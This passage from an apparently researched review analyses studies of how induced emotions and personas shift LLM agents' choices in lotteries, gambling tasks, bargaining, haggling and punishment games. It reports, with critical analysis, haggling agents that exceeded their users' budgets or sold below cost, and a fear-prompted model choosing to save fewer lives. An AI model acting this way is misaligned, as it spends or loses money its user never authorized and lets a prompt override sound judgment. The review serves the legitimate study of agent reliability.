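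Now lower ρ to 0.8 and leave everything else alone. The prize is worth 100^0.8 = 39.81 and the sure amount 50^0.8 = 22.87, so

ΔU = 0.55 × 39.81 − 22.87 = −0.97,

and the agent gambles only 28% of the time. Alternatively, keep ρ at 1 and raise β to 2. The 55% chance now has a weight of 0.55² = 0.30, the lottery is worth about $30, and the agent practically never gambles.

A frightened agent could therefore refuse this lottery because extra money matters less to it or because it expects to lose. Refusals alone can't distinguish these explanations, however many there are. An agent has to accept some lotteries before anyone can estimate the point at which it starts refusing. Tak and colleagues couldn't fit a stable curve for the larger Qwen3-8B because it gambled so rarely under a fear prompt.

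### What the fear and anger prompts did

Under a neutral prompt, Qwen3-4B came close to maximizing expected value. It switched sharply from the sure amount to the lottery once the lottery was worth more, and its fitted ρ was about 1. Half of the lotteries in the grid are worth more than the sure amount, so a model that behaves this way gambles about half the time. Qwen3-4B was cautious only when the odds were unknown. Given two urns with the same prize, it strongly preferred the one with a known 50% chance of winning.

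Tak and colleagues told the model to pretend to feel an emotion, with a strength from "very low" to "very high". With fear, the model almost never gambled at any expected value tested, even when the prompt asked for only mild fear. With anger, it gambled more, even when the lottery was worth less than the sure amount.

Two features of the experiment inflate the fear result, which is far larger than the human one. First, no lottery in the grid is worth more than 15% above the sure amount. By the formula above, an agent with accurate weights and a ρ below about 0.72 would therefore refuse all 320 lotteries. Such an agent is substantially risk-averse but would not refuse all risk. Second, the neutral model switches very sharply between accepting and refusing, so a moderate change in its preferences can turn many acceptances into refusals. People choose less consistently, so the same change would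 move their average less.

A second test gives better evidence of an extreme effect. Tak and colleagues offered the model coin flips in which the possible gain and loss each ranged from $5 to $14. With the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B refused them all, including the chance to win $14 or lose $5, which is worth $4.50 on average. On money alone, that refusal is justified only if a loss weighs at least 2.8 times as much as an equal gain. The neutral model weighed them about equally.

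The anger result is harder to interpret because the prompt also made choices less sensitive to expected value. A model that ignored the amounts and picked at random would accept half of the bad lotteries, far more than the neutral model does, without any preference for risk. It would also accept only half of the good ones. Accepting more bad lotteries is therefore evidence of risk seeking only if the model doesn't also reject more good ones.

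The written reasoning suggests that the models worked out how a frightened or angry person would answer. In one trace, Qwen3-8B restated its instructions as pretending to be a human in fear whose mind jumps to worst-case scenarios. It then reasoned that a scared person would want security and took $100 today over $105 tomorrow. If the prompt includes an instruction to think about worst cases, some of the pessimism comes from that instruction rather than the word "fear".

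In a more extreme example of this role-play, Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose between saving one life for certain and saving either three or five. The model calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, considered whether a moral judgment should depend on fear, and chose to save one life because the user had asked it to act afraid. The researchers selected this single example, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs. But human fear can't explain a preference for certainty here, because both options are certain to save someone and the uncertain one always saves more.

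When Tak and colleagues induced fear by activation steering instead, the shifts were smaller and the choices still depended on the payoffs.

### Agreement among other models

The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 (a 2024 model, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 7B from 2025. The thinking models had the clearest curves, with gambling rising steeply as the lottery improved. Under fear, Qwen3-8B almost always refused to gamble, as did the smaller Qwen model. Olmo's thinking version also became more cautious in the coin-flip test, but mainly by requiring a larger gain before accepting any loss.

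When models answered without thinking, their choices often barely depended on the expected value. Some shifted in the expected direction under an emotional prompt, but their choices without the prompt hardly reflected a risk preference. In the coin-flip test, the fitted curves for several of these models implied that they were more likely to take a gamble when the possible loss was larger. These models probably didn't understand the task, so the emotional prompts may have changed only their guesses, as with the small Qwen model in the racing game.

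Thinking therefore makes a model's choices more rational under a neutral prompt, but it also lets the model reason from an assigned emotion to a choice that fits that emotion. Developers can't assume that a model which gambles sensibly under a neutral prompt will still do so when another part of the prompt assigns it a mood.

### Four decks and an imagined scene

Experiments on this question go back to at least 2023, when Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues published *Inducing Anxiety in Large Language Models Can Induce Bias*. They reported that language models given anxiety-inducing text explored more in a two-armed bandit, a game in which the player learns by trial which of two options gives larger rewards. The models they tested are now far out of date, but later researchers adopted the method of having a model imagine an emotional scene.

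*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined that method with the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test from 1994. The player starts with a loan of 2,000 points and repeatedly draws from four decks. Two decks give 100 points per draw, but their penalties produce a net loss in the long run. The other two give only 50 points per draw, but their penalties are small enough to leave a net gain. Each pair contains one deck with frequent small penalties and one with rare large ones. The player has to learn all this by drawing.

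To induce anger, the researchers asked the model for a scene of about 100 words that would make it angry, without naming the emotion. One model described a friend who lost a job after months of hard work while a callous employer made jokes about company culture. The researchers then inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's own answer to "How are you feeling right now?" Next, they gave the agent the rules of the game, including instructions to maximize its points and avoid the bad decks.

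Ho and colleagues tested whether the scenes expressed the intended emotions. Three people sorted 80 scenes into anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness, and got 73, 76 and 79 right. This manipulation check confirms what the text conveyed, but not whether the scene still affected the model after 20 or 40 rounds of points and penalties.

The main comparison used four small open models from 2024 or 2025: GPT-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. Each ran in three agent designs. The Query agent was given a list of its past draws and their results. The ReAct agent wrote brief reasoning before each choice. The Reflexion agent kept a brief written strategy and revised it during the game. Each pairing of model and design played 18 games in a neutral condition and 18 in an angry one, with the same random seeds, so the payoffs and deck orders matched.

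The score is the number of draws from good decks minus the number from bad ones, so moving one draw from a bad deck to a good one adds 2. The table shows how much anger changed the average score over the first 40 rounds.

| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.00 | +1.67 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.78 | −3.44 | −0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.56 | +0.11 | −1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.33 | −4.00 | −4.78 |

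None of these 12 differences is statistically significant. Ho and colleagues also tested the first 20 rounds, the next 20 and the final profit, for 48 tests in all, and only two had p-values below 0.05. Both concerned the Qwen3-4B ReAct agent, which scored 1.78 lower in the first 20 rounds and made 18 percentage points less profit. Chance alone would produce an average of about 2.4 such results in 48 tests. Ho and colleagues conclude that anger has no reliable average effect.

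That conclusion is fair for any single row and column, but the table as a whole mostly shows declines. Nine of the differences are negative, two are positive and one is zero. Profit fell in 10 of the 12 combinations. If each were an independent coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. However, they aren't independent, because three agents share each model. GPT-oss-20b also shows no decline on average. Still, the results are compatible with a small harmful effect of about one extra bad draw in 40, the average across the table.

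The experiment could also have missed larger effects in some agents. Ho and colleagues calculated the smallest difference they had an 80% chance of detecting in a block of 20 rounds. It was 6.1 to 8.0 points for Reflexion agents, or three to four draws out of 20, and 1.2 to 4.6 points for the other two designs.

Some agents did not appear to learn even in the neutral condition, so they were poor subjects for testing whether anger impairs learning. In that condition, the Query agents running Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama did worse in rounds 21 to 40 than in the first 20. The Qwen2.5-7B ReAct agent scored exactly zero in both blocks of all 18 neutral games and ended each game with zero profit, which would make sense if it had rotated through the decks.

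### Where anger did make a difference

After finding no general effect, Ho and colleagues looked at how the agents explored. They define lock-in as the first round of a run of three identical choices. Anger made the Qwen2.5-7B Query agent lock in about 11 rounds earlier (d = −1.29, p = 0.0003) but made the GPT-oss-20b Query agent lock in later (d = 0.85).

The Qwen result is more reliable than the GPT result. A common way to allow for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. For the 12 combinations of model and agent, the threshold becomes 0.0042, which the Qwen result easily meets. It would still pass if one also counted the 48 tests above and another 12 on how many decks the agents tried. The GPT result misses even the 0.0042 threshold, because with 18 games per condition, a d of 0.85 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.015. The GPT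 effect may be real, but it is weak evidence that anger has opposite effects on different models.

Even the Qwen result needs a replication, because the researchers turned to these measures only after the main comparison had found nothing, and they could have defined lock-in in other ways. The Qwen agent was also one of those that didn't learn in the neutral condition. With anger, it took about four more of its 40 draws from the bad decks. This was the largest change in the table, but it could be chance (p = 0.093). An agent that commits early to the wrong option is a plausible danger in real tasks, so this one comparison is worth repeating with several hundred games.

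When the GPT-oss-20b Reflexion agent drew mostly from bad decks in the first 20 rounds, it tended to recover in the next 20 in the neutral condition, but less so in the anger condition. Ho and colleagues also modeled how strongly the agent's choices followed each deck's average past result, and found that they followed it less closely under anger in rounds 21 to 30. They conclude that anger makes agents less sensitive to penalties, but their evidence comes mainly from one model in one agent design. The pattern was weak in Qwen3-4B, and Llama showed little sensitivity to the emotion.

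### Why the two studies may disagree

Tak and colleagues' most dramatic result is about fear, whereas Ho and colleagues' detailed tests are about anger. The two studies disagree only on whether anger changes choices, and they measured different things. In the lotteries, gambling more means taking more risk. In the deck game, the score separates profitable decks from unprofitable ones, and each pair includes a deck with rare but severe penalties. An angry agent could therefore move to the riskier of the two profitable decks without changing its score.

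The most important difference is probably how the emotion was induced. Tak and colleagues named the emotion and told the model to pretend to feel it, so a model that ignored the emotion would have disobeyed the instruction. Ho and colleagues gave the model an upsetting story and then a game, without asking it to let the story affect its choices. If naming the emotion is what matters, models differ from people. Tak and colleagues note that emotions affect people more strongly when their source is less obvious.

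The tasks also differ in how much an emotion can reasonably affect choices. The lottery prompts set no goal, so a frightened agent can legitimately prefer the safer option. The deck game tells the agent to maximize its points, and every round provides new evidence about how to do so. By round 40, the agent has a long record of gains and losses to weigh against the angry story. This feedback might erase an emotional effect that would be visible in a single choice.

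Differences between the models make the studies even harder to compare. Both include a version of Qwen3-4B, but Tak and colleagues drew their main results from its thinking mode, while Ho and colleagues used the July 2025 version, which has no thinking mode. In the lottery experiments, thinking made the choices respond clearly to payoffs. All the models in both studies are small or old by current standards, so neither study is good evidence about frontier agents.

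One experiment could separate most of these explanations by giving the same models both tasks, once after an instruction to pretend to be angry and once after an imagined scene. If only the instruction changed choices, and did so in both tasks, the models would mainly be following directions. If both prompts changed choices, but only in the lottery task, the deck task's feedback or stated goal would be the likelier reason for the difference. Adding "maximize your winnings" to the lottery prompt would distinguish between the two.

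## Emotional prompts in cooperation and bargaining

In a lottery, an emotion can only change how an agent treats its own money, but in a game with another player, the emotion can also be directed at that player. An angry agent, for example, may give up money just to deny it to the other player. An emotional prompt could therefore make an agent take more, or just make it harder to reach an agreement with.

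### Four games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT*, Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first study of emotional prompts in strategic games. They used January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers tested anger, sadness, happiness, disgust and fear, each in three forms. The simple form named the emotion without giving a cause, as in "now you are angry, which can affect your choices". In another form, the co-player had caused the emotion, for example by plagiarizing the agent's ideas in the anger version. In the external form, the cause was unrelated to the co-player, such as plagiarism by a different colleague. All the emotional prompts said that the emotion could affect the model's choices, but the neutral prompt did not, so a model that changed its play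 may have been responding to that hint rather than to the emotion.

The models played the dictator game, the ultimatum game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated coordination game called Battle of the Sexes. In Battle of the Sexes, both players get nothing unless they pick the same option. One option gives the agent $10 and its partner $7, and the other reverses the amounts. In the repeated games, every opponent was a simple program, such as one that always cooperated or one that alternated between its two moves.

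Without an emotional prompt, GPT-3.5 gave away about a third of the money in the dictator game, close to the human average of 28%. It gave less when prompted to be angry at the recipient, but more when the prompt said a different colleague had plagiarized its ideas. As the responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-3.5 prompted with anger rejected every offer, even when it would have received almost all the money. When asked to reason step by step, it accepted more of the favorable offers, though still far fewer than self-interest would justify.

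Fear made GPT-3.5 accept fewer offers as a responder, but according to Mozikov and colleagues' summary of the human research, it does not change how often people accept them. This contradicts their claim that the direction of GPT-3.5's changes in this role perfectly matched that of humans.

GPT-4 was steadier, and most emotions changed its offers little. In its neutral state, it offered exactly half the money as both dictator and proposer. The table shows the direction of each change.

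| Emotion | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer | Acceptance as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Lower (simple or co-player form) | Lower | Lower |
| Disgust | Same | Lower (simple form) | Same |
| Fear | Same | Lower (simple form) | Same |
| Happiness | Same | Same | Higher |
| Sadness | Lower (co-player form) | Lower (co-player form) | Same |

The evidence for these directions is thin. The researchers ran each setting only five times and reported no significance tests. They also set the temperature to zero, so the repeated runs add little information.

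### Why anger stood out

Anger was the only emotion that made GPT-4 less generous or less willing to accept offers in all three bargaining roles. It also led both models to defect more in almost every version of the prisoner's dilemma, especially when the co-player had caused the anger. Mozikov and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback gave GPT-4 a strong preference for fairness, which anger could override.

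The content of the prompts may explain part of the effect. The anger story describes a real wrong, whereas the disgusting co-player smells bad and the frightening one shouted at somebody else. A model might give a plagiarist less than half on grounds of fairness. But the simple form, which mentions no wrong, also reduced GPT-4's gifts, so this can't be the whole explanation. Anger is also commonly associated with retaliation, which all these games allow. Fear has no such obvious response in the dictator game, where the recipient can't do anything to the agent.

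When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, anger no longer reduced how much it gave in the dictator game. In the lottery experiments, by contrast, models that reasoned before answering followed the assigned emotion most closely. The prompts' wording may explain the difference. Tak and colleagues told their models to pretend to feel the emotion, while the dictator game prompt said only that the emotion could affect the choice, so a model could consider it and then ignore it.

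Emotional prompts sometimes raised GPT-4's earnings. In the coordination game, neutral GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option against a program that alternated, which earns $10 every other round, or $5 per round on average. When prompted with fear or anger, GPT-4 learned by the third round to match the program, which earns an average of $8.50 per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, neutral GPT-4 defected every time against the same alternating program. This was the best strategy because the program's moves did not depend on GPT-4's. Fear made GPT-4 cooperate in some rounds, and it earned $1 less each time it did.

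Any extra sentence in the prompt might have disrupted GPT-4's habit, and the researchers did not test an irrelevant one, so the results don't show that fear and anger themselves made it more adaptable. In a published log of the coordination game, GPT-4 prompted with anger wrote that anger "might incline" it towards spiteful choices, then picked its partner's preferred option as the safer one. In the next round, it wrote that this option could earn $7 even if the partner chose the other one, when in fact both would get nothing. At least some of the apparent cooperation may therefore have come from misreading the rules.

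### Later tests of more models

*EAI*, a follow-up that Mozikov, Severin and colleagues published later in 2024, added models such as Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral, games for more than two players, and a set of ethical judgments. Emotional prompts affected small and open models the most, and even positive emotions sometimes reduced cooperation. In the ethical judgments, two Llama 2 models tended to call any situation wrong when prompted with negative emotions. This raised their scores on situations that really were wrong and lowered them on the others. An average over both would have hidden much of the change.

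Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern. Positive emotions made models judge actions as more acceptable and negative emotions made them judge actions as less acceptable, but these effects were weaker in more capable models. This fits the contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but moral judgments are not evidence about how an agent handles money.

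Other researchers have prompted models with bargaining characters, such as a "cunning" negotiator, instead of emotions. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steers emotions inside the model rather than prompting for them.

### Haggling in 36 combinations of moods

The games above allow only one or two kinds of move, whereas agents in the haggling experiment by Luca and colleagues can express an emotion through a whole conversation. The researchers assigned each buyer and each seller one of five emotions or none, which makes 36 combinations. Each pair haggled over each of the 350 products three times at each of two budgets, with the same model playing both sides. Across five models, this makes 378,000 negotiations.

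The table gives the results by the buyer's emotion, averaged over all six kinds of seller. The "emotion only" column comes from a repeat of the experiment without the behavioral instructions.

| Buyer | Deals, full prompt | Deals, emotion only | Discount when a deal closed | Rejected | Ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.39% | 0.41% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 12.4% |
| Fearful | 3.52% | 3.59% | 17.4% | 54.9% | 41.6% |
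| Sad | 6.35% | 6.04% | 10.0% | 59.1% | 34.5% |
| Surprised | 13.09% | 11.70% | 8.0% | 55.7% | 31.2% |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 15.21% | 8.6% | 56.9% | 27.7% |
| Happy | 28.91% | 28.87% | 10.1% | 30.3% | 40.8% |

Happy buyers got a slightly larger discount than neutral buyers and closed nearly twice as many deals. The trade-off that Luca and colleagues describe, in which happiness leads to more deals but weakens the buyer's bargaining position, appears only when happy buyers are compared with fearful ones.

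Fearful buyers' advantage disappears once failed negotiations are counted. If every product cost $100 and each kind of buyer negotiated 100 times, happy buyers would close about 29 deals at $10.10 off, saving $292 in total. Neutral buyers would save $132 and fearful buyers only $61. The fearful buyers' average discount also weights every model equally, even though DeepSeek-R1's fearful buyers closed only about 14 deals in 12,600 attempts. Without that model, the average falls from 17.4% to 15.8%.

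The seller's emotion mattered less. Surprised sellers closed deals in 17.98% of negotiations, about three times the 5.95% rate for angry sellers. Angry sellers earned more on each sale, with an average markup of 17.8% over cost compared with 10.7%, but surprised sellers' total markup over the same number of negotiations would be nearly twice as high.

The pattern for buyers held in all five models, but its size varied. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, happy buyers closed 28.2% of deals and neutral buyers 22.8%. With DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 34.5% and 7.7%. A developer who tested only Gemini could easily conclude that a cheerful prompt makes little difference.

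### One negotiation in dollars

A buyer can win concessions and still fail to reach a deal. In an invented example, a pair of headphones retails for $100 and cost the seller $70. The buyer has $120 to spend, so any price from $70 to $100 suits both sides.

An angry buyer offers $60 for headphones listed at $100 and calls the list price an insult. The seller drops to $90, then to $80 after the buyer complains again, and the buyer walks out. The seller has conceded $10 per round, but there is no sale.

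A happy buyer asks politely for a better price. The seller lowers the price to $97, then $94, $92 and $90, and the buyer accepts. The seller concedes only $2.50 per round, a quarter of the angry buyer's rate. Yet this buyer gets the headphones for $10 off, and the seller makes a $20 profit.

Luca and colleagues measure concessions in the same way. If p₀ is the retail price and p_T the seller's price after T rounds, the average concession is

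(p₀ − p_T) / T.

Dividing by T can inflate the figure for short negotiations, such as those with angry buyers.

The published concession rates are also less trustworthy than the deal rates. The products range from $6 groceries to a $12.5 million property, so a few expensive homes dominate any average in dollars. The researchers convert those averages into percentages by dividing them all by about $1.5 million instead of by each product's own price. The resulting rates are hard to reconcile with the discounts. Sellers facing happy buyers supposedly conceded 4.5% per round over nearly 14 rounds, which suggests a total drop of about 61%, but the completed deals averaged only 10% off. The failed negotiations may account for part of the gap. Still, the concession rates need to be calculated for each product before anyone relies on the claim that anger wins large concessions.

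### Impossible deals and the emotion-only control

With the experiment's low budget, the headphone buyer would have only $56. Any price would violate the buyer's limit, the seller's limit, or both, so an angry buyer who walks away has made the right decision.

Half of the negotiations used a budget that made a valid deal impossible. Luca and colleagues combine both budgets in their deal rates, which makes the rates hard to interpret. If every deal had come from the half in which a valid deal was possible, happy buyers would have closed 58% of the possible deals, neutral buyers 31% and angry buyers under 1%. These figures are upper limits, because some deals came from the other half.

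The neutral buyers were a weak baseline. They had 20% more than the retail price and could have bought the product at any time, yet they failed to do so at least 69% of the time. Happiness therefore looks more like a partial remedy for agents that were bad at closing deals than a bias that distorts sound bargaining. Reporting the two budgets separately would show whether happy buyers were better at recognizing good deals or just more willing to accept offers.

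The behavioral instructions are another problem because they seem written for sellers. Agents prompted with anger were instructed to "resist aggressive discount requests", those with fear to protect margins, and those with happiness to aim for strong margins. A buyer has no margins and receives no discount requests. The paper prints only one list for both roles, so buyers either received instructions that made little sense or had a separate set that the paper omits.

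The instructions mattered little for any of the emotions. In the emotion-only control, the largest change in a buyer's average deal rate was 1.4 percentage points, for surprise. The behavior must therefore have come from the models, presumably from what they had learned about how angry or happy customers act.

The control also gives a rough measure of noise. When both agents were neutral, neither version of the prompt mentioned an emotion, so the two experiments should have given the same deal rate, but the rates were 16.44% and 18.70%. A two-point gap between conditions, such as the one between surprised and neutral buyers, could therefore be noise. The gaps between angry, neutral and happy buyers are far too large to dismiss as noise.

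The paper's inconsistent description of its human check is more concerning. In the text, the agreement of roughly 72% to 86% is a test of whether people recognized the assigned emotions. But according to the table's caption, it measures whether people agreed with the helper model that a buyer had accepted, refused or continued. If the caption is right, the helper disagreed with people in 14% to 28% of cases, and nobody checked whether people recognized the emotions. The helper might, for instance, classify a grudging "fine, I'll take it" as a refusal. However, agreement was not unusually low for angry buyers, so such mistakes probably don't explain why they almost never bought.

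### Whether the limits held

The result most relevant to safety is how often agents broke their limits. A buyer that exceeds its budget spends money its user never authorized, and a seller that goes below cost loses its user's money. Luca and colleagues report these violations for each model but not for each emotion, so the experiment does not directly show whether an emotional prompt weakens a spending limit.

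The reported rate at which buyers went over budget ranged from 0.35% with GPT-4o-mini to 1.80% with DeepSeek-R1. Sellers reportedly went below cost at a rate of 0.24% with DeepSeek-R1 and 2.70% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers call such violations relatively rare, but the paper is inconsistent about how the rates were calculated. Its formula divides by all negotiations, most of which ended without a deal and so couldn't break a limit. If the formula is right, DeepSeek-R1's buyers overspent in about 20% of completed deals, and Gemini's sellers went below cost in about 19%. The paper's text instead describes the rates as shares of completed deals. If that is right, violations were rare.

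If the formula is right, DeepSeek-R1's deal rates imply that its angry, fearful and sad buyers account for at most a quarter of its overspending, because they closed so few deals that this holds even if every one was over budget. At least three quarters must have come from neutral, surprised and happy buyers. An agent that buys more often has more chances to overspend, so this doesn't show that happiness made the model careless with money. The share of each emotion's deals that went over budget would be a more useful comparison.

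GPT-4o-mini's completed sales to fearful buyers averaged 4.1% below cost, so at least some sellers must have broken their limit. Its sales averaged 2.7% above cost with neutral buyers and 14.9% above with happy buyers. But the sellers also lost money in total dollars with neutral buyers, probably on a few expensive items, so fearful buyers didn't create this weakness, though they may have made it worse. The other four models' sales to fearful buyers averaged between 3.6% and 7.3% above cost.

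Each model haggled only with itself, so the experiment also didn't test how a cheerful buyer would fare against a different model. In a real market, a shopping agent would meet sellers running other models, which might be better at exploiting its cheerfulness.

### Paying to punish unfairness

In the experiments so far, the prompt told the agent what it felt. In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead asked agents to report an emotion about something they had just seen. The researchers never told the agents to be angry, so this is not an induced emotion in the sense used here.

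In their game, one player splits 30 points with another, with splits ranging from 15 each to 20 for the first player and 10 for the second. The agent observes the split and has 10 points of its own. It can accept the split or pay that round's cost, from 0 to 9 points, to reduce the first player's share to zero. Punishing leaves the second player's share unchanged and never gains the agent any points. Each agent played 60 rounds, one for each combination of six splits and ten costs.

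The study compared 4,068 LLM agents with 1,159 adults. The agents came from only four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all released by May 2025. Each model played 1,017 personas based on the ages, genders and psychological test scores of real participants. The large number of agents makes the averages precise, but other models might behave differently.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished heavily as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, and cost influenced them less. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. An agent that punished every unequal split would give up 225 of its 600 points and destroy 900 of other players' points. If this punishment reflects anger, the anger makes the agent poorer, as it did for GPT-3.5 in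 the ultimatum game and for the angry buyers.

The instructions may have encouraged such a sharp threshold. They told the agents that an equal split may indicate fairness and that other splits are "not absolutely fair", which comes close to stating the rule the models followed. But people who read similar instructions responded more gradually, so this wording can't fully explain the threshold unless models take such statements more literally than people do.

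For all the models except GPT-3.5, reported emotion correlated more strongly with punishment than it did for people. The correlation between how positive an agent's report was and how often it punished was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, but only −0.19 for people. However, the sample answer in the agents' prompt showed a negative feeling, then a decision to punish, then a positive feeling, so a model that imitated the sample would produce the same pattern.

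Wu and colleagues found stronger evidence when they removed the request for an emotional report. Their estimates imply that asking for the report roughly doubled the odds of punishment (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) for people and for o3-mini. It multiplied the odds by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5. Asking an agent how it feels can therefore change what it does, so evaluators who add such questions to a test can affect its results.

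Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models' decisions may pass through an intermediate emotional state. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a strongly negative number is more likely to continue with a matching action. The researchers ran a useful control in which participants solved sums instead of reporting emotions, but only with people. People punished slightly more after reporting an emotion than after doing sums (d = 0.19), although the test treated each person's ten choices as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result.

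Running the same control with the models would show whether any extra numerical task increases punishment. A more informative control would ask them to rate the split's fairness without mentioning feelings. If that rating increased punishment just as much, the models would be following their own stated judgment of the split, and emotion would have no special role.

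## Assigned personas in gambling, sharing and competition

An emotional prompt gives an agent a mood, while a persona gives it a character, which can include views about money, risk and other people. Personas vary in how directly they specify the agent's choice. "You are a nurse" leaves the model to infer whether a nurse would gamble, while "You always take the bold option" largely determines the choice. The table shows four example personas, from least to most explicit, for an agent choosing between a certain $5 and a lottery.

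| What the persona contains | Example |
|---|---|
| A bare role | You are an accountant. |
| A trait or backstory | You are an orderly person who dislikes surprises. |
| An attitude to risk | You think that gambling is rarely worth it. |
| An instruction | When a choice involves risk, take the safe option. |

A large effect is more informative when the persona calls for the behavior less explicitly. An agent told to be cautious is following its instructions when it refuses the lottery. If an agent refuses because it was told it is an accountant, the model has probably learned to associate accountants with caution, which the prompt never mentioned.

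### Roles with and without power

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) compared a minimal role, "You are a helpful assistant", with seven other system prompts in dictator games with $10 to divide. These included an empty prompt and the long prompts that four companies wrote for their own chatbots. Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, tended to split the money evenly. The short prompts hardly changed that, except with Mixtral.

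Some of the company prompts had more effect. Those for DeepSeek and Grok made GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash more generous, but the one for Claude changed little. Claude 3 Haiku stayed near an even split throughout. These prompts contain many instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered.

Demographic details add little. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (December 2024), Ma gave agents random combinations of age, sex, education, income and occupation, plus a four-letter Myers-Briggs personality type such as INTJ. Ten models played 10,000 dictator games each. For GPT-4o, neither the personality type nor any of the demographic details Ma analyzed had a significant effect on giving. With more than 9,500 usable games, even a fairly small effect should have shown up.

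Other models responded to some persona details, but inconsistently. Several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models gave more when their persona had a higher household income, while Qwen2.5-72B gave less. The lack of an effect in the weakest models means little. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reported amounts that added up correctly in only 5.4% of its games.

The situation often mattered more than the persona. In a version of the game where the agent could also take money from the recipient, seven of the ten models, including GPT-4o, transferred significantly less on average. GPT-4o's choices therefore changed in an experiment where its assigned persona made no difference, although this isn't strictly a framing effect because the agent had more options.

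A role may influence an agent more when it gives the agent power over another. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) simulated a prison in which one agent played a guard and another a prisoner. The guard's goal was to keep order, and the prisoner's was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Some prompts assigned only the roles, while others also described the guard as abusive or respectful and the prisoner as rebellious or peaceful.

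All five models are now outdated. Conversations failed in 90.5% of cases with Mistral and 72.75% with Mixtral because the agents swapped roles or spoke out of turn, so the results come from Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2. Automatic classifiers detected toxic, harassing or violent language even when the prompts assigned only the roles, but the amount depended mainly on the guard's personality.

It is unsurprising that a guard is abusive when its prompt describes it that way. The role-only result is more interesting, but some prompts also warned that the conversation might become toxic, and some mentioned the Stanford Prison Experiment, a 1971 study in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Every conversation had a guard and a prisoner, so there was no comparison with agents of equal rank. The classifiers also measured hostile language, not the use of power to take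 something.

The prisoners' success is closer to resource acquisition, because they were trying to gain access to something. With Llama 3, they got the yard time in 65% of conversations but escaped in only 3%. In 91% of the escape conversations, the prisoner never tried to persuade the guard, although its prompt gave it the goal of escaping.

### Backstories and traits

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote backstories for 20 Portuguese characters, including a car salesman who always thinks of his own financial gain and a history student who refuses to take advantage of anyone. Four small open models played each character in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma against a GPT-4.1 mini agent with no assigned character. In each round, the agents exchanged messages and then chose at the same time whether to split or steal. The payoffs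 matched the earlier prisoner's dilemma example (3 points each if both split, 1 each if both steal, and 5 for stealing from an agent that splits).

Both agents split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%, even though several characters were openly selfish. The models may still have been following the selfish backstories, because a selfish player who thinks ahead should split for most of the game. Against a partner that copies the agent's previous move, always splitting earns 45 points over 15 rounds, while always stealing earns only 19.

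The effect of a persona depended on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B split in every round of most sessions, while Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B used a wider range of strategies. A developer who tested selfish characters only on Phi-4 might conclude that backstories are harmless.

Characters in a group labelled "Analytical" exploited their partner more than those labelled "Self-Interested", which seems to run against the personas. However, Leon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the characters by personality, and the Analytical group contains only a detached rationalist and an economics student who loves betting and prefers a big win to safety. The student's backstory already favors stealing, so the label may be misleading. The group's result also rests on only 16 sessions, eight per character.

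*Mimicking Human Emotions*, an early bargaining experiment from 2024, used more direct trait words. It assigned seven characters, including selfish, cunning, altruistic and desperate ones, to four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a 2023 version of GPT-4) in a buying and selling game. Aggressive and self-centred characters did better than altruistic and cooperative ones. Angry buyers in the later haggling experiment almost never closed a deal, so an aggressive character may not have the same effect as an angry mood, though the two games also differed in other ways.

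A persona can also contain measurements instead of adjectives. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) describes personas built from 21 indicators of economic behavior. These personas made responders in the ultimatum game act more like people but worked less well for proposers.

### Attitudes to risk in a foraging game

These experiments use different games and models, so they can't show whether more explicit personas have larger effects. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) provides a better test because it compares several kinds of persona in one game. It used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. In each of 120 rounds, an agent chose one of nine locations. Location 1 gave 1 point, location 2 gave 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. A predator attacked more often at higher-numbered locations,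 and each attack deducted 10 points. The agents knew the rewards but had to learn the risk of attack from experience.

The researchers wrote eight personas about risk in general, without mentioning the locations or the predator, and tested each on 50 agents. They then estimated how each agent valued a location L:

value = V × (L²)^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ.

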